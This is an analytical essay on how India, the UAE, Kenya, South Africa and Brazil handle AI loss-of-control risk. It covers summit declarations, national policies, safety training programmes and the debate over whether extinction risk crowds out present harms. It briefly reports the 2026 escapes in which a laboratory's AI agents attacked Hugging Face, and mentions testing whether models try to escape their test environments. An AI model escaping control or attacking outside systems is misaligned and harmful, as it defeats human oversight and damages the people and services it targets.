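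The projects show what the government wanted. The first round included work on reducing bias, protecting privacy and explaining AI's decisions. In the second, a committee chose five projects from more than 400 proposals, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025). Three of the winners detect deepfakes, one measures gender bias in language models for farming, and one looks for security weaknesses in generative AI. None concerns loss of control. The ministry had set the themes in advance, so the result is weak evidence about what Indian researchers wanted to study.

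People disagree about whether India has an AI safety institute. In March the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as already at work. In October the Hindustan Times (2026) ran an opinion piece headlined *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*. The disagreement is probably about whether a network that awards projects counts as an institute, or whether an institute has to be a laboratory that tests models.

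Ravindran became more worried after the escapes of 2026. In September, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) wrote in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* that the laboratory whose agents attacked Hugging Face had taken about two months to understand what had happened, and had needed Hugging Face's own disclosure to do so. They called for mandatory incident reporting, whereas Ravindran's committee had proposed a voluntary system ten months earlier. They also wanted experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

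Ministers have been slower to change course. Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that month that the government still saw no reason to slow AI down. The finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, warned about AI, but her examples were cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation (Chatterjee, 2026, *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*). On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper had not appeared by 6 December and that the ministry blamed developments in advanced models. It is unclear whether the delay means the government is rethinking its position.

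### The Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, three months after the committee published its guidelines. The summit's declaration (Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It has seven themes: skills, access for poorer people, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, sharing AI resources, and economic growth. The passage on trustworthy AI supports security and industry-led measures but does not mention loss of control.

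Companies also made promises, including one to provide evidence on jobs, skills and productivity (Global Government Forum, *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, 2026). Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

The host's choice of theme and the need for agreement explain the declaration's omission of loss of control better than the absence of effective altruists in Delhi does. Britain, the United States, Estonia and the Netherlands endorsed the same text, and India's own experts had named the risk in November. The final list of endorsers has 90 countries, the European Union and a United Nations agricultural fund, and a text that all of them can accept shows very little about what any one of them thinks.

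### The Emirates, Kenya, South Africa and Brazil

National policies are more informative than summit declarations, but someone who reads only a strategy's main headings can miss a sentence like the one the Dutch government wrote in 2024.

| Country | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Delhi declaration, 2026 | Main subjects of national AI policy | National text on loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
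| India | Signed | Endorsed | Growth, access, deepfakes, bias | November 2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | Signed | Endorsed | Investment, computing power, public services | None known |
| Kenya | Signed | Endorsed | Infrastructure, data, research | None known |
| South Africa | Did not sign | Did not endorse | Skills, infrastructure, inequality | None known |
| Brazil | Signed | Endorsed | Individual rights, rules for risky uses | None known |

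The United Arab Emirates has had a minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, since 2017. Its national security adviser, Tahnoon bin Zayed, also chairs G42, the country's main AI company, so commercial and security interests are well represented among its rulers' advisers. A 2024 national charter calls for human oversight of AI, but mainly so that people can correct errors and bias, which is a very different concern from a system that resists correction.

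Kenya was a founding member of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, although it had no such institute itself. Its AI strategy, published in March 2025, focuses on infrastructure, data and local research. Kenya's good relations with the United States and Britain probably explain its membership better than any domestic alarm about AI.

The Indian committee's summary of South Africa's twelve-pillar policy framework emphasises human-centred AI and economic inequality. Brazil's Senate asked a commission of jurists to prepare its AI bill. Lawyers tend to start from people's rights, and the bill sorts AI systems by risk and puts duties on those who build and use them. The choice of advisers seems to have mattered in Brazil, as it did in France, but neither choice had much to do with the number of effective altruists in the country.

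### Missing advocates, other priorities or little power

Indians themselves most often cite their country's lack of power over AI as the explanation. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs an Indian technology company, told Business Standard that the country was "overwhelmingly a deployer of others’ models, not a frontier trainer". He would keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trained at frontier scale, but make rules for uses such as hiring and credit binding. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) also thought adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than existential threats. A government that cannot inspect or delay a model built in California has little reason to fund research on how that model might escape.

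The Emirates seem to have said less about loss of control than India, though they should have said more if weakness were the main reason for silence. They have money, computing power and their own language models. G42 signed the Seoul safety commitments, and an Abu Dhabi state fund has invested in OpenAI. By the standard applied earlier to France and Canada, the country has a second-tier laboratory.

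Other priorities explain more. All five governments say openly that they want AI for growth or public services, and many of the harms they worry about are already happening. In India, for example, the committee noted that women are the main victims of fake pornography.

A lack of advocates can't be the whole explanation, because the argument had reached officials in most of these countries. Four of the five governments signed a declaration at Bletchley that warned of problems of control, and India, Brazil and Kenya each nominated an expert to advise Bengio's report. Advocates may matter more for what happens after officials hear the argument. Ten months after India's committee named the risk, its chair was still asking for independent experts to inspect AI systems.

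### Training local experts

People connected to the communities have tried to develop advocates for AI safety in some of these countries. In Nairobi, the ILINA Program, founded by the lawyer Cecil Abungu, trains young African researchers in AI safety and governance. AI Safety South Africa runs courses in Cape Town. Condor Camp introduced Brazilian university students to global catastrophic risks, including those from AI.

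These programmes are small and recent, and none is known to have changed a national policy. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a related Spanish-language group, did its most visible policy work in the region on how Argentina could feed people if a volcanic eruption or nuclear war blocked out the sun, rather than on AI.

A count of graduates would be weak evidence of influence, because someone trained in Nairobi may take a job in London, where the institutes and funders are, and add to Britain's expertise instead. Better evidence would be a former fellow on a drafting committee, or a proposal from one of these groups that later appeared in a ministry's text. India's guidelines came about without either, through a university centre the government already trusted.

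### Does extreme risk crowd out present harms?

Some critics would say these countries lose nothing by lacking such communities, because their governments are free to focus on the people AI actually harms.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp make the philosophical case for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions. They argue that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by so many future people that it always outweighs discrimination and surveillance. They add that the probabilities are personal guesses and that the calculation leaves out rights, which cannot simply be added up and traded. They do not dismiss long-term risks, but think this reasoning leaves no room for other concerns.

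This is a fair objection to a strict form of longtermism, but it applies less well to governments, which rarely reason that way. The Indian committee put loss of control fifth on a list of six without any calculation about trillions of future people. Officials can worry about runaway AI, as they would about a dam bursting, because it might hurt people who are alive now.

Their evidence of influence is mostly about money and access. Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety, and a fellow that one of its programmes placed in Senator Martin Heinrich's office. None of this shows that work on present harms lost anything, because donors who worry about extinction might well have spent the money on pandemics instead.

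They also argue that a focus on extreme risk suits AI companies because it does not threaten their profits. The AI Now Institute, which shares many of their concerns, supplies evidence against this. Companies may like talking about extinction, but much of the industry fought the safety bill on catastrophic harm that California's governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI lobbied against the bill fifteen months after its chief executive called regulation essential.

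The AI Now Institute claims that worries about existential risk "often eclipsed" material harms in the policy fights of 2023. Its evidence, press reporting about Sunak's advisers and Kamala Harris's speech in London, shows that people complained about the balance at the time. The British government's actions support the claim better. It narrowed its summit to frontier AI, and its institute no longer gives bias as an example of its research. The cause is still uncertain, because the institute dropped bias as it turned towards national security.

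The American record, by contrast, suggests that concern about dangerous models and concern about discrimination do not compete for attention. Biden's order of October 2023 dealt with both, and the AI Now Institute itself calls the order and a later memo on the government's own use of AI "bright spots". If the two concerns had been competing, one should have gained when the other lost, but in 2025 the Trump administration turned against both kinds of rule.

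Defenders have tried to measure directly whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Writing on the communities' own forums in 2023, Erich Grunewald looked at signs of interest in present harms, such as internet searches and funding for groups that work on them, and found no decline as talk of extinction grew. This is suggestive, but ChatGPT made people more interested in everything about AI, and interest in present harms might have grown even faster without the warnings about extinction.

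In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States to read different headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which remained the greater concern. This is good evidence that people can worry more about one risk without worrying less about others. Ministries are different because they must divide limited staff and budgets among risks, and nobody has run a comparable test on officials.

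The countries in this section are a rough substitute for seeing what governments would do without these communities. If the communities were what kept governments from dealing with present harms, India should have had strong rules against those harms. It has acted on deepfakes, but its committee rejected a general AI law and asked regulators to avoid "compliance-heavy" requirements. Protection from bias competed with growth and investment there, not with concern about extinction. Brazil has gone further towards binding rules with just as little influence from effective altruists, so the absence of the communities does not determine whether a country adopts such rules.

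Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who works for an Indian AI testing company, told Business Standard that he wanted a regulator that could demand tests and delay a release. He wanted the tests to cover Indian languages, accents, caste and religion. The staff running those tests could also check whether a model tries to escape its test environment. But India chose only five projects in its second round, and adding one on loss of control would have meant finding more money or dropping a project on deepfakes, gender bias or security.
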